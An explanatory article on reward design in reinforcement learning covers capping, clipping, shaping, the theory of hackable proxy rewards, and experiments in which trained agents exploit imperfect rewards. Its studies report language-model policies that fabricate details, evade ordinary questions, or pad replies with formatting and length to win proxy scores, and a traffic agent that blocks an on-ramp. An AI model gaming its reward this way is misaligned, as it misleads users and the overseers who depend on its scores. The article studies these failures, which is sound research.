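# Capped, relaxed and decoupled rewards in AI training, and what agents learn from them

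## What does it mean to cap, relax or decouple a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Researchers first applied reinforcement learning to games and robots, and it is now also a standard stage in training language models such as ChatGPT.

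Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches at random. After many episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish) it settles on a sensible policy, roughly "heat when the room is below 70". What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of its rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

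$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a point of reward three steps away is worth about 0.73 of a point now.

The thermostat's reward leaves out things the household cares about, such as the heating bill. Nearly all rewards have such gaps. The true reward scores what the designers want, but usually nobody can measure it on every output, so training relies on a measurable substitute, the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward misspecification as the proxy's failure to preserve the true reward's preference ordering. An agent is reward hacking when it raises the proxy without achieving what the designers intended.

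Designers who distrust a proxy can replace it or change how it determines the reward. A capped reward has an upper limit, so extreme scores earn nothing extra. A relaxed reward gives credit to outputs below the intended standard, often because a strict check would almost never give any reward. A decoupled reward either does not depend on success at the task or uses feedback that the agent's action cannot influence.

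### Reward models and verifiers

When the agent is a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole text that the model writes in reply. In the usual set-up, as Lambert explains, the reply does not determine the next prompt, so an episode has a single step, one reward covers the entire reply, and discounting drops out. (Longer episodes return when a model works through many turns or uses tools.)

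The reward comes from one of two sources. A reward model is a second network, trained on judgements of which of two replies is better. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability that reply A beats reply B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A 1-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a 3-point lead means a 95% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero or ceiling, and anyone who wants to cap them has to choose where.

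A verifier is an automatic check that marks an output right or wrong. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a model trained with both sources. For mathematics, the verifier compared the final answer with the known one. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. For general requests, the team trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies, and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with labelled replies. They did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had found that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. In the last stage of 1,700 steps, they used the preference rewards only for the final 400.

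Verifiers are harder to fool about what they check, but they don't check much. Wang and colleagues point out that a test of final answers gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to a correct guess preceded by invented reasoning.

Both kinds of training commonly add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

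$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The divergence D is the average, over the policy's own replies, of the logarithm of each reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, leaving it less free to pursue reward. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. Their penalty therefore restrained drift within each 400-step interval but did not penalize the total drift over training.

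### From rewards to updates

Training still has to turn a reward into a change in the network. The usual intermediary is the advantage, which measures how much better an output scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the output likelier next time, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets the strength of the push. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes the baseline from the outputs themselves. The policy writes a group of G outputs to one prompt, each receives a reward, and output i gets the advantage

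$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four outputs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the successful output is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. The squared differences add up to 0.75. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433, so the advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The formula for a sample's standard deviation divides by three instead, which gives 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of divisor among the things the estimate depends on.

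Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, which Lambert discusses, omit the division and keep only the reward minus the group mean (0.75 and −0.25 here). Guo and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per question. If only one is right, its reward is 0.94 above the mean, and the division raises that to 3.87. If eight are right, each one's reward is 0.5 above the mean, and the division raises that to 1. The division therefore gives more weight to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Lambert regards this as a bias, though omitting the division weakens the training signal from hard problems on which only one attempt succeeded.

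The advantage is relative, so adding the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't change it. If all the outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards provide no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) links this limitation to tasks that are too easy or too hard. Avoiding it is a large part of the reason to relax a strict check.

### One coding task under several rewards

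Suppose a prompt asks for a small program, graded by ten tests. The policy writes four programs, which pass 10, 8, 6 and 3 of the tests. The designers want a program that works, so a strict verifier gives a reward of 1 for passing all ten tests and 0 for anything less. The four rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, as in the earlier case.

Capping a reward requires a scale that extends beyond the cap. If each test is worth one point and the total is capped at six, the four programs now earn 6, 6, 6 and 3. This is called clipping, which researchers also applied to the scores of Atari games. A smoother alternative is a curve that flattens as the score rises, so that each additional test adds less than the one before.

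"Relaxed" has no settled technical meaning. Papers use terms such as lenient verifiers, soft rewards and partial credit for different designs, including a pass mark of six tests instead of ten, a score anywhere between 0 and 1, and points for separate parts of a task. In a mild example of partial credit, Guo and colleagues added a format reward, for enclosing the reasoning in designated markers, to the accuracy reward at equal weight, so a wrong answer in the required format still earned some reward.

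On its own, that format reward is also decoupled from correctness, because an answer's layout doesn't affect whether it is right. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trains models on math problems using format and length as reward signals instead of ground-truth answers. In the most extreme case, a coin toss decides the reward for each program.

Decoupling can also be a safeguard when an agent has access to the machine that runs the tests and might affect its own score. Designers can execute one program and collect feedback on another that the policy produced independently for the same task. The executed program may still interfere with the scoring, but it earns no reward for doing so. The term also has looser uses. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and Wang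 and colleagues use "process-outcome decoupling" to describe a model whose stated reasoning doesn't match its answer. In both cases, the reward still depends on the output.

The GRPO formula shows what each design does to the same four programs (advantages with division by the standard deviation, dividing by four):

| Reward | 10 tests passed | 8 passed | 6 passed | 3 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
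| Strict: all ten tests or nothing | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Partial credit: one point per test | 1.26 | 0.48 | −0.29 | −1.45 |
| Capped: one point per test, at most six | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Lenient: pass mark of six tests | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Decoupled: correct layout, which all four have | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit makes the program that passes six tests slightly less likely, while the cap and the lenient pass mark reinforce it exactly as strongly as the program that works. The cap and the lenient pass mark have the same effect on this group, but they can differ for programs that pass fewer than six tests. A capped score is still higher for five tests than for three, whereas a pass mark of six treats both as failures. A reward set by coin toss would make each of the four programs more or less likely at random, and over many tosses each program's advantages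 would average out at zero.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Not every change to a reward alters what an agent should do. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant multiplies every policy's expected return by that constant, so the best policy stays the best, whatever the environment. A KL penalty complicates this. Doubling the reward then has the same effect as halving β, and the policy that maximises the combined objective moves further from the reference. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the constant before it gets that far.)

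A less obvious harmless change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then pay a bonus for each move from state s to state s′:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that shaping does not change which policies are best. The discounted shaping rewards over an episode of T steps sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), because the intermediate potentials cancel in pairs. The starting state does not depend on the policy. The end term vanishes in an endless task with discounting and a bounded potential; in a task that ends, it vanishes if the potential of every end state is set to zero. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*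 (2022) states that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, which is useful because trained policies are rarely the best possible.

Suppose a coding agent edits a program step by step, and let the potential be the number of tests the program currently passes, with γ = 1. The agent loses a point when an edit breaks a test and regains it when an edit repairs the test, so repeating the cycle gains nothing. A bonus of one point for every newly passing test, with no penalty for breaking one, would reward the agent each time it broke and repaired the same test.

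*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem's converse. Apart from rescaling by a positive factor and adding a constant, shaping is the only reward change based solely on the transition that preserves the best policies without further assumptions about the environment or the reward. A cap does not have that form. When an episode is a single reply to a prompt, shaping with a zero end potential subtracts the same amount from every reply to that prompt, and GRPO would cancel that amount. But the cap at six subtracts four points from the program that passes ten tests and nothing from the program that passes six.

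A cap can do damage in two ways. First, it creates ties. If the reward is capped at six passed tests, passing six is as good as passing ten, so policies that stop at six are also among the best. Second, it can reverse a ranking when results are uncertain. Suppose one approach always passes six tests, while a more ambitious one passes ten half the time and four otherwise. The ambitious approach averages 7 against 6 without the cap, but 5 against 6 with it.

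Flattening the score with a smooth curve avoids the ties but still reverses the ranking of the two approaches. With the curve 1 − e^(−n/3), where n is the number of tests passed, the safe approach scores 0.865 and the ambitious one 0.850, even though the curve never misorders two individual programs. So a proxy can order outputs correctly, which is the criterion in Wang and colleagues' definition of misspecification, and still favour the wrong policy. A cap is harmless in some tasks, for instance when no policy can reach it or when the reward is already 0 or 1 and the cap is 1, but it is not guaranteed to be harmless in general.

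### Clipping the reward and clipping the ratio

"Clipping" has a second meaning in this field, and it has nothing to do with the reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, from which GRPO inherits its update rule. Their method reuses each batch of outputs for several updates, and without some restraint those updates can become destructively large. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and maximises the average of

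$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token (a word or piece of a word) that had a probability of 0.10 belongs to an output with a positive advantage. Raising the token's probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. Clipping removes the incentive to go past these limits, but the probability can still pass them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping bounds neither the ratio itself nor the KL divergence. The starting probability is also reset with every batch, so ten successive rises of 20% would multiply a probability by about six.

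Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Training without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. Language models can be trained with a much larger ε. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10. This lets a token's probability rise elevenfold before the incentive to raise it further stops, and it leaves the lower limit without effect, since a ratio of probabilities cannot fall to −9. They report that a lower value can cut off the learning signal for many tokens and that a higher one may make training unstable.

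Ratio clipping does not change the reward or the advantage computed from it. An output with an inflated score therefore keeps its inflated advantage, and the policy moves toward it in smaller steps. Reward clipping shrinks that output's advantage but does not limit how far the policy can eventually move. "Relaxed" can also describe the policy update rather than the reward. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as relaxing the constraint on policy updates, meaning that DAPO raises the threshold for clipping the ratio.

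## Why does training on an imperfect reward distort behaviour?

How much damage an imperfect reward does depends on how the proxy ranks whole policies as well as single outputs, as in the example of the flattened test score. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking in terms of how rewards rank policies, and proved that very few imperfect proxies are safe under that definition.

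### Hackable pairs of rewards

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no change of policy that raises the expected proxy return can lower the expected true return. Hackability depends only on whether such policies exist, not on whether training would find them.

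Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. The true reward is one point for each room it cleans (attic, bedroom and kitchen), but the proxy gives a point only for the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and halves the true one, so the pair is hackable.

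Adding a point for the bedroom to the proxy solves the problem as long as the robot always follows a fixed plan. A plan that scores higher on the new proxy cleans at least one more of the two rooms the proxy rewards and loses at most one true point by skipping the kitchen, so its true reward can't be lower. But a policy may also choose at random, as language models usually do. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, earning 1 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, averaging 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable again.

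### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The coin toss is an instance of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the rewards are equivalent, meaning that they put all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. A constant proxy meets the second condition, but an agent can't learn anything from it.

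The proof rests on visit counts. The visit count F^π(s,a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is its visit counts multiplied by the rewards and added up:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The return is therefore linear in the visit counts. If each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, the policies with the same return lie on a flat surface. Two rewards give two such surfaces through any given policy. If the surfaces cross, there is a wedge between them where one return is higher than at that policy and the other is lower.

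Two rewards can rank individual replies identically but rank policies differently. Suppose replies A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 0. An episode is one reply, so the visit counts are the probabilities of the replies. Always writing B earns 1 under either reward. A policy that writes A with probability p and C otherwise earns an average of 3p in true reward and 2p on the proxy, so it matches B at p = 1/3 in true reward but at p = 1/2 on the proxy. At p = 0.4 it earns 1.2 in true reward and 0.8 on the proxy, so switching to always writing B raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

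The wedge disappears only if the proxy, like the true reward, rises twice as much from B to A as from C to B. The proxy is then the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. (In tasks with several steps, equivalent rewards can also differ by potential-based shaping.) Ranking the replies correctly is not enough, because the value of a policy that mixes replies also depends on the size of the gaps between their rewards.

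Ignoring bad policies doesn't help much, because the argument works in any region of policy space, however small, where the action probabilities can vary in every direction. The set of policies within a small margin of the best return contains such a region, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that if at least two policies have different visit counts, then any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

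A language model falls between the two cases. Its probabilities vary continuously, but it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and reply, so it cannot adjust every probability independently. This means the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the policies a particular network can represent. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without a full region, only some of which permit unhackable pairs.

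A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. The definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward can make a proxy count as hackable even if training would never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and concede that such cases may make their definition too strict.

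### Leaving distinctions out of a reward

A designer might accept a proxy that is merely coarser than the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call one reward a simplification of another if the first preserves every tie between policies, never reverses a preference and turns at least one preference into a tie.

Suppose that cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points respectively, and the proxy gives one point per room. Over fixed plans, this proxy is a simplification, since a plan that covers more rooms is always worth more. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the proxy reverses a preference, because it gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom together, which are worth 2.5, and only 1 point for the kitchen, which is worth 3. Roughly, leaving out details is safe when all of them together matter less than any single detail that the reward keeps.

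That condition is hard to meet. Over all stochastic policies, the theorem rules out every simplification except a reward that gives every policy the same value, because a simplification is a special case of an unhackable pair. For instance, the cap at six passed tests is a simplification among policies that each write one fixed program, but it stops being one when policies with varying results, such as the ambitious approach, are included.

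Even with a finite set of policies, designers cannot always choose which distinction between them to drop. Skalse and colleagues describe a two-state environment where the agent's action determines the next state. It has four deterministic policies, and rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 conceivable orderings. For one of these 12, a reward can tie the two worst policies and keep the rest in order, but no reward can tie the middle two without making all four equal or changing the order of the others.

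They conclude that a reward for a narrow task cannot safely substitute for people's broader values, because the two rewards will be hackable. This conclusion holds only to the extent that the strict definition is the right standard. More modestly, they recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

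### Sudden shifts in more capable agents

The theorem does not show how often training produces the harmful policies. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt measured this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They wrote nine faulty proxies of three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance, for instance by penalising lane changes too lightly. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different measure of the same goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error measures the goal in only part of the system, such as traffic speed near one junction.

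The experiments varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the available actions and the noise in the observations. More capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. Five of the nine proxies led to reward hacking, and in four cases the true reward fell abruptly at some level of capability.

One such shift occurred where an on-ramp joins a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but used average speed as the proxy. Smaller networks learned to merge into the traffic, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and block it, which kept the cars on the highway moving fast. Although the stopped cars never finished their commutes, they reduced the average speed only slightly.

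Pan and colleagues called these shifts phase transitions. They matter for testing because a proxy that works well with a weak agent may fail with a stronger one, without a gradual decline to give warning. The other four proxies were also imperfect but did not produce hacking in these experiments, so a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking.

Researchers have since used the benchmark to test ways of repairing faulty rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written proxy and learn a correction to add to it. They collect preferences between the behaviour of the proxy-trained agent and that of a reference policy, then adjust the reward where the proxy disagrees with those preferences. The training objective favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour over raising the score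 of the preferred one, because they think most faulty proxies over-reward some behaviour. On this benchmark, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy misspecified only if its best policy earns less true reward than the best policy available. By that definition, the proxy for replies A, B and C is not misspecified, because always writing A is best under both the proxy and the true reward, but the two rewards are still hackable. Which definition is more useful depends on how close training gets to the optimum. An agent that reaches the optimum will write A, while one whose training stops early could end up with a worse policy than it had before.

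### A model of neglected quality

Knowing that a reward can be hacked is not enough to predict which parts of the behaviour will suffer. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to predict this with a model from labour economics, treating the policy as the worker. Holmström and Milgrom used this model in 1991 to show that workers with several tasks shift their effort toward whatever their employer can measure.

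They assume that quality has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and that evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are. The policy responds to evaluation and has a limited budget of effort. Effort on one dimension improves only that dimension, with diminishing returns. The designers value total quality W, the sum of each dimension's quality multiplied by its weight w_i, while the policy behaves as if it were maximising a sum with different weights:

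$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if dimension } i \text{ is measured} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

Here r_i is the positive weight the reward places on a measured dimension. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far evaluation, rather than the designers' own aims, drives the policy. Under these assumptions, Wang and Huang prove that the policy puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions and that W is lower than the same effort could have made it.

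Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the policy has 100 units of effort to divide between them, and quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 50 and 50, which gives W = 14.1. If the reward measures only the first dimension, with r₁ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the policy's weights become 1 and 0.5, so it splits its effort 80 to 20 and W drops to 13.4. At λ = 0.9, the split is about 99 to 1 and W is 10.9.

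Wang and Huang's result does not hold for every evaluation system that reports fewer dimensions than quality has, although they present it that way. Suppose the evaluation reports only one number, W. One number is fewer than two dimensions, so the assumption about evaluation holds, but a policy that maximises W chooses the 50–50 split and loses nothing. The distortion comes from the formula for the weights, which assumes that some dimensions have no effect on the reward. The conclusion requires weights that are out of proportion to the designers' weights, which is also what made the rewards for A, B and C hackable.

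The distortion comes from error in the score, not from the number of dimensions the score reports. They anticipate an objection about overall scores and reply that a single score controls only one direction of change. But if that is the direction in which W increases, movement in the other directions leaves W unchanged. Some distortion is still likely, because nobody has a score that equals W for a realistic task.

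The distortion also depends on effort being limited. With unlimited effort, a policy that cared even slightly about the unmeasured dimensions would have no reason to neglect them. If the same effort improves several dimensions, as careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence, the unmeasured ones benefit from the reward for the measured ones. Wang and Huang say that this overlap weakens the distortion without removing it, but they don't prove it for the general case.

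The model also yields a "distortion index" for each dimension, which is the policy's weight divided by the designers' weight. An index above 1 doesn't guarantee that the policy over-invests in a measured dimension, although Wang and Huang claim it does when effort is equally productive everywhere. For example, suppose three equally valued dimensions have indices of 1.1, 3 and 0.5, with square-root returns as before. The best split is a third each, but the policy divides its effort about 12%, 86% and 2%. The first dimension loses effort despite its index of 1.1 because the second is over-rewarded much more. A low index is still a warning sign, since the dimension with the lowest index always loses effort when the indices differ and every dimension receives some effort.

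When an agent uses tools, each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring 55 dimensions and 20 bring 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the measured share of these dimensions shrinks toward zero as tools are added. Wang and Huang infer that reward hacking must grow without bound, but their proof shows only that a loss exists, not that it grows with the unmeasured share. One reliable test of the final outcome could also cover many interactions at once.

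### What policies learned from two reward models

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) observed which behaviours grow when two equally accurate proxies make different errors. They took two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and fine-tuned both on conversations in the same way. They also built proxy reward models from the same two base models. They trained these proxies on preference labels from what they call the gold reward, a stand-in for true quality that averages the scores of two larger reward models.

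The Qwen proxy learned faster, so they gave it only 3,000 pairs of replies, against 20,000 for the Llama proxy. Both then predicted the gold reward's choice on 79.8% of unseen pairs. The team trained each policy against each proxy for 600 steps, with a KL penalty and three runs per combination. (Separate runs added audits.)

To measure exploitation, Wang, Du and colleagues rescaled both rewards by their spread over a common set of replies and computed

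$$\text{unbacked share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

If the proxy score rises by 2 units and the gold score by 1, half of the proxy gain does not reflect better quality. The policies were then asked 300 factual questions and about 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. An honest reply to a question in the second group says that the policy cannot verify the item.

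| Policy | Reward model | Unbacked share of proxy gain | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before training) | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | none (before training) | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
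| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in the gold reward. Quality stopped improving but did not collapse. In one run with the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the unmatched share of the proxy gain rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty.

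These percentages assume that one unit of rescaled proxy reward equals one unit of rescaled gold reward. They also include more than learned exploitation. The proxies' scores had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward, so if the relationship were linear, merely picking replies with high proxy scores would leave roughly 30% of the gain unbacked. Better reward models reduce this part. When the team chose the highest-scoring of 64 replies from an untrained policy, the unbacked share fell from 42% with proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 17% with proxies trained on 80,000.

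Policies trained against the Qwen reward model answered nearly every question and invented details about almost every nonexistent item. Policies trained against the Llama reward model mostly stopped answering, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. They fabricated far less, but this was hardly a gain in honesty, because they withheld answers to ordinary questions they had previously answered correctly.

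Neither reward model could check facts, but they led to different behaviour because they scored different replies highly. On replies written before training, the Qwen model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty for the two policies. The Llama model scored them no higher than honest uncertainty in the Qwen policy's replies, and about half a standard deviation lower after training. The Llama policy's behaviour is harder to explain, because that policy also learned to deflect even though the Llama model initially scored invented details in its replies 0.56 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. Perhaps deflection scored even higher, but the comparison covered only fabrication and honest uncertainty.

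Training left sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion, almost unchanged. Both reward models scored sycophantic replies about the same as other replies, while the gold reward scored them 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Invented details and evasive answers, by contrast, spread when the proxy rewarded them. A fault that a proxy neither rewards nor penalises can therefore persist without growing. This qualifies the prediction that unmeasured quality suffers, because how much it declines also depends on whether the proxy rewards something that displaces it.

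Some of the learned habits were superficial. Removing headings, lists and other formatting cut the excess proxy reward by 35% for the Qwen policy under the Qwen reward model, but by at most 4% for either policy under the Llama reward model. Replies also grew longer, from an average of 218 tokens to 847 in one combination of policy and reward model. Together, length and the habits that simple rules could detect accounted for at most half of the excess.

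The policies and proxies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the rates of fabrication and deflection may not carry over to larger models. There is some evidence of the formatting habit in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In three publicly released model series, the share of replies with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat in the final stage, where the reward came from verifiers.

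## What changes when each reward is clipped?

Designers usually use a proxy reward because they cannot measure the true one. In an Atari game they can measure it, because the score is on the screen. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, still trained on a clipped version of the score so that one program could learn many different games.

### Why DQN clipped its rewards

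DQN learned to play a variety of Atari games using the same settings for all of them. Its neural network estimates the value of each action, which is the expected return after taking it. Training moves each estimate toward a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state.

The size of these targets varies widely between games. In Pong every reward lies between −1 and 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. Larger targets produce larger errors, and so larger updates. In the network's last layer, the updates grow in proportion to the targets. In the layers below, they grow with the square of the targets, so targets a thousand times larger can lead to updates a million times larger. They grow with the square because training multiplies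 the error by the last layer's weights, which are also larger when the targets are larger.

The learning rate multiplies every update, so a single rate cannot suit both kinds of game. A rate high enough for Pong could let one ghost disrupt everything the network has learned, while a rate low enough for ghosts would make learning Pong extremely slow. DQN avoided the problem by replacing each reward r with

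$$r_{\text{clip}} = \max(-1,\ \min(1,\ r))$$

It also clipped the errors (the differences between targets and estimates) to the same range.

### How clipping can reverse a choice

Suppose one route through a game leads to five items worth 10 points each, and another leads to two items worth 200 points each. Ignoring discounting, the first route gives 50 points and the second gives 400. After clipping, each item gives a reward of 1, so the total reward is 5 for the first route and 2 for the second. An agent that maximises the clipped reward therefore takes the first route, which gives an eighth as many points as the second.

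Most Atari games give rewards outside the range from −1 to 1, so clipping them to that range mostly makes an agent maximise how often it scores instead of how much. Clipping also shrinks losses, so a manoeuvre that earns one point twice and then loses 500 has a return of −498 in the game but +1 after clipping. If a game awards 400 points all at once, they count as 1, but if it awards them ten at a time, they count as 40. The limit applies to each reward, not to the total, so the agent still gains by collecting more items.

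Clipping changes nothing in Pong. It is also harmless in any game whose non-zero rewards are all the same size, because it only rescales them. In other games, the clipped reward is a proxy for the true reward, and it can rank policies in the wrong order.

### Rescaling the targets instead

Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for a way to keep updates at a manageable size without changing what the agent maximises. Their method, Pop-Art, tracks a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on the normalised target

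$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Each new target Y changes the mean from μ to (1 − β)μ + βY, where β is a small number that sets how quickly old targets lose influence. A running average of Y², updated the same way, is used to compute the standard deviation. The normalised target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, however large the reward is. For β = 0.0001, this limit is about 100.

Changing μ and σ on their own would distort the values the network has learned. Suppose μ = 10 and σ = 5, and the network outputs 2 for an action, giving a value of 5 × 2 + 10 = 20. If a run of high scores moves μ to 30 and σ to 20, the same output would give 20 × 2 + 30 = 70, even though the action hasn't changed. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same time, so the output becomes −0.5 and the value is still 20. The agent compares actions by these unnormalised values, so an item worth 200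 points still counts for twenty times as much as an item worth 10.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games and measured the typical size of the gradient, which determines each update, in every game. Across 95% of the games, these sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, almost four with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art.

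Some agents also behaved differently without clipping. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. With Pop-Art, scores were also much higher in Gopher and Centipede, and in Frostbite they rose from less than half the human level to nearly human level. Scores fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

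Scores also fell in Time Pilot. Trained on the true reward, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art agent's lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away count for little. Clipping happened to compensate for this by reducing the reward for shooting the mothership.

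Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human play, the median difference was 0.4% in Pop-Art's favor and the mean was 34%. A few very large gains therefore account for most of the mean. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reward clipping, because the Pop-Art agent also trained without DQN's error clipping and with better-scaled updates.

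### One network for all 57 games

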